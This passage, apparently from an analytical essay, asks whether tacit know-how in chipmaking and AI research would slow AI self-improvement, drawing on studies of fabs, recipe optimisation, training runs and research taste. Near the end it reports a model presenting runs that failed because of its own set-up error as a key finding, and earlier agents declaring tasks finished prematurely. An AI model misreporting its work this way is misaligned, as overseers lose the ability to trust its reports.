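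ASML's own history is better evidence about pushing the frontier forward than any attempt to catch up with it, because ASML had no one to copy. It spent 18 years finding out things that nobody knew, funding that work, and waiting for parts such as mirrors that take months to make. If a new design needed, say, eight successive sets of mirrors at six months each, that would take four years however clever the designers were. An AI system might need fewer sets because it made better predictions, or might find a faster way to polish mirrors. How much of the 18 years it could save depends on how many of the unknowns it could settle by calculation rather than by building the machine, and we can't learn that from the history of catch-up efforts.

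## How AI systems could acquire tacit knowledge

In every case so far, people learned from other people or rebuilt what other people knew. These cases apply to AI only if the objection's fourth premise is true, that AI systems would depend on the same slow contact with experts, machines and materials. The premise was very plausible when programmers had to write out every rule that a computer followed. It is weaker now, because AI systems can learn from examples that nobody has explained.

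### Polanyi's paradox

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell to explain which jobs computers had taken over. A programmer can automate payroll because an accountant can state the rules. Nobody can state the rules for recognising a friend or calming an angry customer, so for a long time nobody could program a computer to do either, a problem Autor called Polanyi's paradox.

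Machine learning can capture knowledge that people can't put into words by working from examples. Polanyi's example of such knowledge was recognising faces, which is now a standard feature of phones. Engineers build a face recognition system without stating any rules for telling faces apart. They supply a large number of labelled photographs, and a training program adjusts the system's internal numbers until the system's answers match the labels.

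A machine may be able to learn a skill that people can't explain, but it needs examples, usually a lot of them, and some way of telling good results from bad ones. Autor recognised that computer scientists were taking this approach, but still thought there were immense obstacles to replacing people in work that needs adaptability, common sense and creativity. Piore takes Autor to mean that machines would never fully replace people's ability to create and maintain tacit knowledge, and calls that conclusion premature, though not necessarily wrong. Whether a machine could learn the tacit skills used in a chip plant depends in large part on whether such examples exist.

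### Where the examples could come from

A fab produces a huge amount of material that nobody intended as instruction, such as machine logs, shift notes, emails, fault reports and old versions of recipes. A new engineer reads almost none of it, but an AI system could read all of it and compare it with the yield. In the invented fab, chips fail if wafers wait too long between cleaning and coating. If the plant's computers log when each wafer leaves one machine and enters the next, a system could find this pattern even though no engineer had noticed that waiting mattered. Records are a good source of things that experts never thought to mention and of knowledge split between several teams. They may also contain secrets that a company keeps out of its publications. They don't help with anything that was never recorded, such as a valve that somebody set by hand years ago.

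AI systems can use recorded demonstrations to learn some of the skills that people can show but can't describe. A camera in the Glasgow laboratory would have recorded how short Checkhov made the suspension and how many days of small changes went into each result, but a system would have needed a touch sensor or many trials of its own to learn how greasy the thread felt.

Some knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has asked for it, like the foreman's trick of judging the dust by whether the clock was visible. An AI system could interview every engineer and technician in a plant and compare their answers. If it had read the logs first, it could also ask about oddities that an expert might not think to mention, such as why the night shift always restarts a certain pump. *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026) reports that leading Japanese companies have begun pilots that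 use AI to pass on workplace know-how. Until recently, companies had mostly used such systems for knowledge that was already explicit. Interviews work badly when experts are wrong about their own skill. The laser builder with four contradictory theories could have given an interviewer four explanations, of which at most one was right.

Sensor data can reveal things no expert knows, because nobody can watch a thousand gauges at once or feel a tiny change in pressure. *EPreNet*, a paper on predicting the shapes that etching leaves, describes other researchers' models that use sensor readings and images to spot machines drifting out of adjustment. Such data show which readings tend to come before a bad batch, but not always which of them caused it. Finding the cause usually requires changing one thing and seeing what happens.

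An AI system can also run trials itself. Trials can uncover facts that have left no trace in any record and show which of several suspected causes is the real one. But they are usually the slowest and most expensive of these channels, because they take up real machines and materials.

### Chip engineers against algorithms

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) compared how cheaply people and algorithms could find a recipe for a step in chipmaking. The researchers, from the American chip-equipment maker Lam Research, simulated the etching of a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide and turned it into a game. Players chose a recipe of settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, and the simulator returned measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost a player $1,000 and each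 batch of recipes another $1,000, based on real costs. Only about 0.003% of random recipes met the target, so random guessing would take about 33,000 tries on average.

Six process engineers played, all with doctorates in the physical sciences. Three had more than seven years' experience and three had less than one. The best, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000. The senior engineers spent roughly half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. Since both groups had similar degrees, the gap roughly measures what years of practice add, though it comes from only six people and one step.

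The researchers then tried three algorithms that use Bayesian optimisation. These algorithms build a statistical estimate of how the settings affect the result, pick a promising recipe, and update the estimate with the outcome. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. They let one of the failing runs continue until it succeeded, which cost $739,000.

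The algorithms did much better when they took over from the engineer partway through. Even with an early handover, the share of runs that beat the engineer rose from less than 1% to 20% for one algorithm, from 2% to 43% for another, and from 11% to 42% for the third. With a later handover, the best algorithm reduced the median total cost to $52,000, half of what the engineer spent alone. Waiting even longer raised the cost again, because the engineer was good at finding the right region but slow at the final adjustments.

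The engineer gave the algorithms only the results of the trials so far and a narrower range for each setting, all of which would fit in a spreadsheet. Narrowing the ranges raised the chance that a random recipe would work from 0.003% to 0.27%, or ninetyfold. The algorithms could use this information even if the engineer couldn't explain the intuition behind it. But they still depended on an engineer with that intuition, and the game covered only one of the hundreds of steps in a real process.

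The algorithms also started with no knowledge of physics or chemistry and couldn't use the pictures. They normally ordered one recipe at a time, which cost more per recipe than the engineers' usual batches of four. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well an AI system that has read the textbooks would do.

Later researchers have tried to supply some of the missing knowledge. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) reports a method that found correct recipes in fewer trials than human engineers or Lam's combined approach did. Bayesian optimisation without human help never found a correct recipe under the same conditions.

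In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model process manuals and let it keep notes on its own trials. The task was to adjust the patterns on a mask, the template for printing a chip layer, so that the shapes print correctly even though light blurs them. Engineers do this with recipes that can contain tens of thousands of lines, and they keep adding special rules for spots that print badly. The reasons for past changes remain "scattered across engineers, code, and logs". After each trial, the model recorded what it had changed, what happened, and under which conditions the lesson seemed to hold. It could look up these notes before the next trial, and its weights never changed.

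The researchers tested it on 20 small areas of chip layout, with ten simulated trials for each. On one type of layer, the average worst error in the position of a printed edge fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres. On the other, it fell from 22.1 to 15.7. Averaged over both, Bayesian optimisation reduced it only from 20.2 to 19.8. That comparison favours the language model somewhat, because the optimiser could adjust only settings chosen in advance, while the model could write new rules. But writing new rules is a large part of what the engineers do. A version that couldn't update its notes reached 8.1 and 16.1 nanometres, so updating them helped a lot on the first layer and very little on the second.

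Li and colleagues used a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But the comparison included no human engineers, and the layouts came from an academic version of an old 45-nanometre process. All the printing was simulated, so the test didn't include physical problems such as a dirty lens or a bad batch of chemicals.

An AI system's trials can also produce knowledge that people can use. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, an algorithm chose the settings for growing thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. The researchers worked out a general rule from its results. A person then followed the rule without any machine learning and nearly matched the algorithm's best film after 58 runs.

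None of these methods removes the need for trials on real wafers. Lam's researchers expect engineers to keep running short of data even when algorithms help them, because each new process needs measurements close to its own target. Each trial costs more than $1,000, and engineers typically run only about a hundred to develop a process.

### Learning a skill once and copying it

The clearest evidence that a machine can learn unwritten skills from some workers and pass them to others comes from customer support, a much easier job than engineering. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as a large software company gradually gave them an AI assistant. The developers had trained the assistant on past conversations, labeled with whether the worker solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the worker was one of the company's best.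 The assistant suggested replies during chats, and workers could ignore them.

With the assistant, the workers solved 15% more problems an hour on average. In the study's 2023 working paper, the gain was 34% for the least skilled and least experienced. Workers with the assistant did as well after two months on the job as workers without it did after more than six. The most experienced workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. This is roughly what we would expect if the assistant was passing on the best workers' habits, since those workers had little to learn from it. The weaker workers' messages also came to resemble those of the stronger workers. Some of the gain remained when the software was down, which suggests that the workers had learned from it.

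Most of the workers did not get the assistant at random, so other differences between them could have affected the result. Alibaba did assign an assistant to its support workers at random, and *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with larger gains in service quality among weaker performers. But support work is unusually easy to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had three million recorded chats of about 40 minutes each, and the company could soon tell whether a chat had gone well. A new chip process offers far fewer examples, and each takes much longer.

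Once a model has a skill, however, its owner can run as many copies as there are chips to run them on. People have to learn separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training takes a year, that an expert can train two people at a time, and that everyone who finishes training then teaches two more each year. The number of skilled people triples every year, so after *t* years it is

N = 3ᵗ.

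If the number of human experts triples each year through teaching, one expert becomes nine after two years and 729 after six. Everyone involved also spends much of that time teaching, as the laser inventor who travelled 86,000 miles found. Suppose a model needs two years to learn the same skill, twice as long as a person. Its owner could then start a thousand copies, while the human method would have produced nine experts. Slow teaching matters much less for models because it has to happen only once.

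Copies of an AI model could also share what they learn. At the 1.0-micron generation, Intel's three factories each spent months discovering much the same things, whereas copies could add their results to shared notes overnight. Copies also wouldn't retire, whereas the makers of Fogbank lost much of their know-how when staff retired. But copies would share mistakes too, and a model trained in one plant may be wrong about the next if the equipment differs. Sharing would probably work best between plants that Intel had already made identical.

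Copying a model doesn't shorten the original learning. New tacit knowledge also keeps emerging from the work as people adapt their methods and machines, according to Piore, who criticises economists for treating knowledge as a stock that people add to deliberately. If Piore is right, each new chip process would bring new know-how that even the best model lacked. The company would have to learn it once per process instead of once per engineer. That is much less learning, but it could still cause some delay in the chip-production loop with each generation.

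### AI inside the leading firms

A chipmaker that runs an AI system inside its own plants mainly has to let the system read the files, ask people questions and propose changes. It doesn't have to transfer its know-how elsewhere.

*인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026), a Korean trade-press report, describes eight months in which Intel used AI agents to look after the equipment that keeps its fabs running, such as the systems that supply ultrapure water, cooling, gases and chemicals. When a reading looks wrong, the agents gather the relevant data and similar past cases, recommend an action, and draft a work order for an engineer to check and approve. Previously, engineers waited for an alarm and then searched through several systems to find the cause.

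Intel now finds faults 30% faster. Automatic work orders have cut technicians' workload by 15% to 20%, and Intel saves more than 120,000 hours of labour a year, equivalent to about 60 full-time jobs. One case saves about $7.5 million a year, and a cooling plant is about 15% more energy-efficient.

These savings are useful, but they are far from automating a fab. The agents look after supporting equipment, not the machines that process wafers, and people still make the final decisions. Access also took some preparation, since the work began about three years ago, when Intel was looking for a better way to analyse its data. Still, the agents show engineers past cases they may never have heard of, which used to depend on asking an experienced colleague.

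*TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC has previewed a kit of AI agents with its manufacturing expertise, meant to speed up chip development as processes become more complex. Such a kit could let customers benefit from what TSMC knows without learning it themselves, much as a turnkey machine does.

An AI system might also learn more at a long-established company than at a newcomer. For *Minds and machines*, Pedota interviewed experts at eight firms built around AI. Pedota argues that theories of absorptive capacity have assumed that only people learn. AI systems learn from statistical patterns in large amounts of data, so a firm's ability to learn also comes to depend on the data it has accumulated, which Pedota calls its "data heritage". A rival can't quickly produce decades of fab records, so AI may increase the advantage of companies that are already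 ahead. The fourth premise is therefore weakest for AI self-improvement as a whole if the leading chipmakers take part, and much stronger for an AI developer that has to manage without them.

### Collins's case against machines

Harry Collins has long argued that some knowledge comes only from living in a society. In *Artifictional Intelligence*, a BCS interview about his book of the same name, he says that AI builders are trying to reproduce the human brain, although human intelligence is essentially collective.

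*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) applies this argument to language models. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor arguing that the usual detector design couldn't work. One of the physicists called the paper professionally done, but they ignored it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the style was slightly off, and it resembled other attacks on relativity that physicists had long since stopped taking seriously. Collins and Thorne think physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking in small groups of specialists. Language models learn from written text and don't take part in these conversations.

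Engineers at chip plants need the same kind of judgement to decide which odd reading deserves a week of work, so the argument applies to them too. But Collins and Thorne make large concessions. They count emails and text messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of spoken conversation, and a company could let an AI system read those messages and could also record meetings. They can imagine placing a language model among physicists to learn from their conversations, as Collins himself learned for 45 years. They think it would still lack the broader training that physicists get before they specialise, as Collins did.

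They also think letting models learn from speech in general would be dangerous, because nobody could control what went in. Scientists keep out bad ideas by limiting who belongs to the group. But a chip company also limits who belongs, and it could choose which teams its AI system listened to.

Collins and Thorne make an exception for "hypernormal" science, their term for work in fields such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely about methods that progress means solving a long list of set puzzles. They see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute to such work. Raising the yield of an existing chip process is probably closer to this than to a dispute about gravitational waves, because electrical tests settle most disagreements. Choosing which new kind of transistor to develop is less like solving a set puzzle.

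Language is a good reason to doubt the stronger form of Collins's view. Collins told Physics Today that science is more like learning a language or culture than passing on separate pieces of information, and Piore writes that one could almost say language *is* tacit knowledge. People learn to speak by living among speakers, but language models learned to write fluently mainly from text. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, acknowledges their startling improvement in handling language. So a machine can learn, by another route, at least some of what people learn from living in a society. But the models had a vast amount of text to learn from, and there is much less on how engineers in a particular plant make decisions.

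Collins and Thorne also reply that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write more. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a deliberately trivial version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known probability puzzle, and about a year later language models could solve it. They attribute this to people having discussed the trivial version in writing, or to developers having corrected the models by hand. That might explain the improvement on one puzzle, but not the results in *VPEvolve*, where the model improved by measuring the effects of its own changes.

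### Hands and unrecorded settings

Another objection is that much skill is physical. Two trials of AI advice for beginners in biology give this some support. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory using either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human teacher. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded,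 compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

AI advice therefore helped much less at the laboratory bench than on the screen, though so few people finished the whole series that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models are also more than a year old, and the people using them were beginners who might not have known what to ask or how to carry out the answer. An AI system that controlled the equipment would not have that problem. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI.

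Wafer processing needs less manual skill than laboratory work, since machines already do most of it in very controlled surroundings. Chipmakers are trying to automate more of the remaining handwork. *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* (Uko, 2026) reports that the three companies are working on a common standard for charging robots as the industry moves towards fabs without people. Installing and repairing machines is harder to automate, because each job is a little different. TSMC's early delay in Arizona came from a shortage of people who could install equipment. Lacking a body therefore seems a bigger obstacle for AI in building new fabs than in running existing ones.

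Missing data may be harder to overcome than the inability to handle equipment. If no sensor records a valve's position, an AI system can't find it in the logs. Engineers can add a sensor, photograph every setting, or vary the valve on purpose, but these measures cost money and don't recover past data. A new process has no past records at all. An AI system could still start with good guesses based on similar processes, as senior engineers do, but it would have to test them on wafers and wait for the results.

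### Companies and workers that won't share

An AI system in one company also can't read another company's files. If a gas supplier changes a filter and the gas starts ruining wafers, a system inside the fab could detect the damage but couldn't read the supplier's maintenance record. ASML, Zeiss and hundreds of smaller firms hold knowledge that a chipmaker lacks, and some of it is their main advantage over competitors. They might let their own AI systems answer a customer's questions without sharing the underlying records. That would help with ordinary faults, but a supplier would still have reason to protect its most valuable methods. Hanson's point about distributed knowledge therefore still mostly holds between companies.

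Employees may also withhold knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that companies generally don't pay their best workers for the conversations that train an AI system. Researchers already study whether people hide knowledge when they know AI may learn from it, and both *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) and *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) cite such work. An engineer who expects the system to take over the job might answer its questions truthfully but incompletely, as the laser builders answered their rivals.

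AI systems could probably acquire much of the tacit knowledge they lack from people paid to teach them. A company that could copy the resulting skill across all its plants could afford to pay these teachers even more than CXMT allegedly paid its recruits from Samsung.

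## How much AI research itself depends on tacit know-how

The software loop runs on chips that data centres already have, so it doesn't need a new fab. Most of the work is writing code, choosing data and running experiments on computers. Any missing know-how that slowed this work would therefore have to be in the heads of AI researchers.

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Researchers make many choices at both stages.

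### How much progress comes from better methods

AI companies rarely publish their models' losses, but Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's figures since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, according to a Chinese report on the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single training run.

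Three older models illustrate how much the second stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Since pretraining had hardly changed, most of the improvement probably came from what researchers did afterwards.

If Kaplan is right, AI progress depends less on know-how about chips, and more on know-how about training, than it might seem. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers use so much of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Finding good methods therefore depends partly on having a lot of chips.

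The 10²⁶ figure also covers only "most" of the models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that the largest Claude models may have used more. Anthropic had a reason to stress that computing power is a poor measure of capability, because it was arguing about how governments and companies should limit AI.

### Diagnosing a run that goes wrong

A large training run can take months, and sometimes the loss suddenly jumps. This happened about 20 times when Google trained a model called PaLM in 2022. The engineers never found the cause, but they could get past a jump by going back to a version of the model saved about 100 steps before it and skipping the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The data alone didn't seem to cause the jumps, because the loss didn't jump when the engineers fed the same batches to a different saved version.

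Meta published the logbook of a similar run that year. Over two months, its engineers restarted the training by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. When the loss went wrong, they tried lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. An engineer who had been through several such runs would have known sooner what to try, even if they couldn't explain why it worked.

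This tacit skill depended on facts that nobody had discovered, and some of it soon became explicit. In 2023 Wortsman and colleagues at Google showed that small models develop some of the same problems when trained at a high learning rate. Researchers could therefore study these problems without training large models, and the team confirmed that two simple changes to the training prevented them in small models too. The sapphire measurement also became more explicit, since it first relied on Checkhov's patience and later on an equation for the length of the wire.

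Larger training runs will probably fail in new ways. But engineers log the loss at every step and can save the model and replay what happened, which nobody can do with a ruined wafer. An AI system would therefore have far better evidence for diagnosing failures in training than in a chip fab.

### Choosing the data

Better data may have contributed more to pretraining progress than better training recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public data collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than twofold a year.

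Anyone could have had those gains by downloading the files, so tacit knowledge wasn't much of a barrier at this small scale and on these fairly easy tests. The leading companies don't publish their mixtures, which specify how much code and mathematics to include and how often to repeat the best sources. This is mostly secrecy, because a mixture is a list of proportions that an employee could write down far more easily than Park could copy out 600 process steps.

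Some of the judgement behind the list is harder to write down, such as what makes one web page better training material than another. But researchers can label examples and train a small model to sort the rest, or train several small models on different mixtures of data and compare the models.

### Judging which small results will hold

Researchers test most ideas on small models because large runs cost too much, but some results change with model size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ calculations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who saw only the result from the smaller run might drop the idea.

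When nobody has tried an idea in a large training run, nobody knows whether it works at that scale, and even the most experienced researchers are guessing. Experience presumably improves their guesses, and that skill is tacit. Researchers can also replace some of the guessing with measurement by testing the idea in smaller runs of several sizes and extrapolating the trend.

Davidson, who works at Forethought, asks instead whether such ideas make forecasts of the software loop too optimistic. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations one year and three times as many the next, and its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model. It would credit its new methods with a 3.3-fold gain. If it had tested them with only 10²⁵ calculations, it might have found a 2.5-fold gain. The second figure is the better guide to a software explosion, because computing power would stay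 roughly constant during one. Davidson expects the correction to be small.

Constant computing power would also keep know-how useful for longer. If the largest run stays about the same size, lessons from one run should remain a good guide to the next, whereas a company that makes its runs ten times larger has to recheck which of its habits still work.

### Research taste

AI researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose experiments that turn out to be worth running. It is the best candidate for tacit knowledge in the software loop, because people with good taste can rarely give rules for it.

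Some of this know-how is only unpublished fact, though. A senior researcher may steer a newcomer away from an idea because a colleague tried it two years ago and it failed. Journals seldom publish such failures, so outsiders repeat them, but a company's computers probably still have the code and results. An AI system that had read all these records would know about more failed ideas than anyone on the staff.

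A shortage of research taste would slow AI systems down without stopping them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can afford 100 experiments a month. If one in ten of its researchers' ideas works, it gets ten improvements. An AI system whose ideas work one time in twenty gets five. This handicap matters because chips are expensive, but it lengthens each round of self-improvement by the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate.

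*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports what researchers expect. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 of them to an interview in August and September 2025, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Participants discussed possible constraints on automating AI research in 16 of the interviews, mentioning computing power in 11 and data in five. The list of constraints doesn't include unwritten know-how by name. But 15 participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that producing ideas was easy and that telling good ones from bad ones was the hard part. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously,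 and that models tend to learn what is typical of their data and miss the exceptions. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas will matter.

That last remark can support either side. If the best researchers are often wrong about which ideas will work, much of what they lack is facts that nobody has discovered yet, and an AI system's disadvantage is only as large as the taste they actually have.

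A professor in the same study saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, which he or she described as an enormous search through possible settings. Participants at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of what the newest models could do, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. The 25 participants weren't a random sample, and ten came through recommendations or personal contacts. The interviews are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

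### Replicating papers from the text

Nobody in Collins's laser study had built a working laser from papers alone. PaperBench, which OpenAI researchers released in April 2025, gives AI systems a similar task. The system gets the text of one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference and has to write the code and reproduce the main results without looking at the authors' own code. A language model then grades the work against a list of requirements that the researchers wrote with the paper's authors. The lists for the 20 papers contain 8,316 separately graded items in total.

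The best system in the first round, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. People who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning also attempted three of the papers. Counting the best of three attempts at each paper, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 on the same papers.

The AI systems mostly lacked persistence, as the Glasgow physicists did when they accepted a result after one morning. Most of the systems tended to stop early, saying that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve, while the people were still making progress when their time ran out. O1 was ahead of the people at first, but they overtook it after about a day. These results therefore don't show that the papers left out most of what a reader needs.

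PaperBench also only approximates Collins's test, because each paper comes with a page of clarifications from its authors. These answer some of the questions a reader would otherwise have had to ask them directly. A cleaner test would give half the systems only the paper, let the other half also question the authors, and compare their scores. If the second group did much better, the papers would be missing something that people can pass on only through direct contact.

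The 2025 scores are a poor guide to today's models. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most useful for AI research have also become harder to measure.

### How quickly rivals catch up

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published very little about the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a comparable model, R1, with a paper describing how it had trained the model and which approaches had failed. Anthropic released its own reasoning model in February. DeepSeek's staff had mostly trained in China, so the company probably didn't get the method by hiring people who had used it at OpenAI. But they knew it could work, which is the same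 advantage Dobson thought the three physicists had over the wartime bomb designers.

The leading companies have stayed close since then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, just behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI that shared first place. The best downloadable model was about as good at cybersecurity as the top private models from six to seven months earlier. Missing know-how can explain at most those few months, and the Chinese developers who make the best downloadable models are also short of chips.

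Researchers often change employers and may carry tacit skill with them, as the laser builders did, so the speed at which companies catch up doesn't prove that the knowledge is explicit. It does mean that such skill moves fast between companies when people are free to move.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies can copy the basic idea of a new method faster than they can get its full benefit. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous blogger, includes a late-2026 post on how fast each company's models have improved. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that Anthropic's pace may have risen because it began using the same method at full scale a year later, rather than because AI had begun to speed up its research. If so, a strong, well-funded company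 needed about a year to master a method that was publicly known to exist. A lack of chips or different priorities could also explain part of the delay.

Secrecy is certainly part of what separates these companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help other companies develop AI faster. Anthropic presumably thinks a rival could learn something useful from reading a few paragraphs, which would mean that this knowledge is secret rather than tacit.

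How easily improvements spread between companies could affect whether AI improvements build on each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder further progress becomes. Improvements build on each other if the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1. Burtsev lists several ways improvements can spread, including published research, shared software, hiring, and access to the same AI models.

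Take two equal companies, with invented numbers. Each has a ratio of 0.7 from its own improvements alone, so neither would take off by itself. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the ratio for the pair is

0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1,

and the two together are self-amplifying. If secrecy or tacit know-how cuts the gain from the other company to 0.2, the ratio falls to 0.9 and the effect fades. So know-how that travels badly could matter a great deal when each company is slightly below the threshold, and would matter much less once a single company had passed it.

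### Work that leaves a record

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so a company has a record of nearly everything its researchers tried. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how this affected the pace of research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

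The estimated acceleration is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the tests, and is 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But if even the lower figures are right, AI systems have learned enough of the craft to be useful, while people still supply much of the taste.

An automated research system can keep records without learning from them. Chen and colleagues describe what researchers call "scientific amnesia", in which such a system gets better results from one project to the next without building up any knowledge of method. They also find that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where it can't. They divide the problem of choosing research directions into checking whether an idea worked and deciding which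 ideas are worth testing. Better tests could help with the first but don't solve the second.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, can pass on a skill that nobody has explained. In the classic demonstration, in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google trained a small network to imitate a larger one that had learned to recognise all ten handwritten digits. They removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. But for each remaining example, the large network gave a probability for every possible answer, so its output for a particular 8 might show that the 8 looked slightly like a 3. After the researchers corrected the small network's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although its training examples had included none.

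Companies that sell access to a model usually show only its text and withhold most of these probabilities, but the text can be enough to train another model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1 or another of its models, to train smaller models that other companies had released. One of these scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, it scored 47.0% and the training took more computing power.

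A distilled copy learns what the original model can do, but its owner doesn't learn how to train the next generation, just as the buyer of a turnkey device doesn't learn how to make one. The exception is a model that is good at AI research. A company that copied that skill would also copy some of the research taste, and could use it to develop its own next model. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to hold back their best models for this reason, and to sell cheaper models distilled privately from them.

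### What companies pay for

High pay for AI researchers is the most obvious sign that some know-how is scarce. In 2025, Meta offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. Companies should not need to pay that much if everything these researchers know were in papers.

But a high price doesn't mean the knowledge takes long to acquire, and a 24-year-old can't have spent decades on it. A company that spent $10 billion a year on computing power for research would recoup the offer, about $62.5 million a year, if the researcher made that computing power about 0.6% more productive. Companies may also be paying for secrets, for a head start of a few months, or to keep someone away from a rival. Once an AI system had the same skill, its owner could copy it without bidding again.

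### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The best recent evidence that AI systems still lack something important is *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports how models did when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's tasks and marked them by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

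In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. People can learn this habit from a supervisor, though a written checklist could include it too. A system that often mistook failed experiments for findings would have trouble improving by trial and error. Weber's critics and supporters had a similar problem, because they couldn't agree on which detectors worked.

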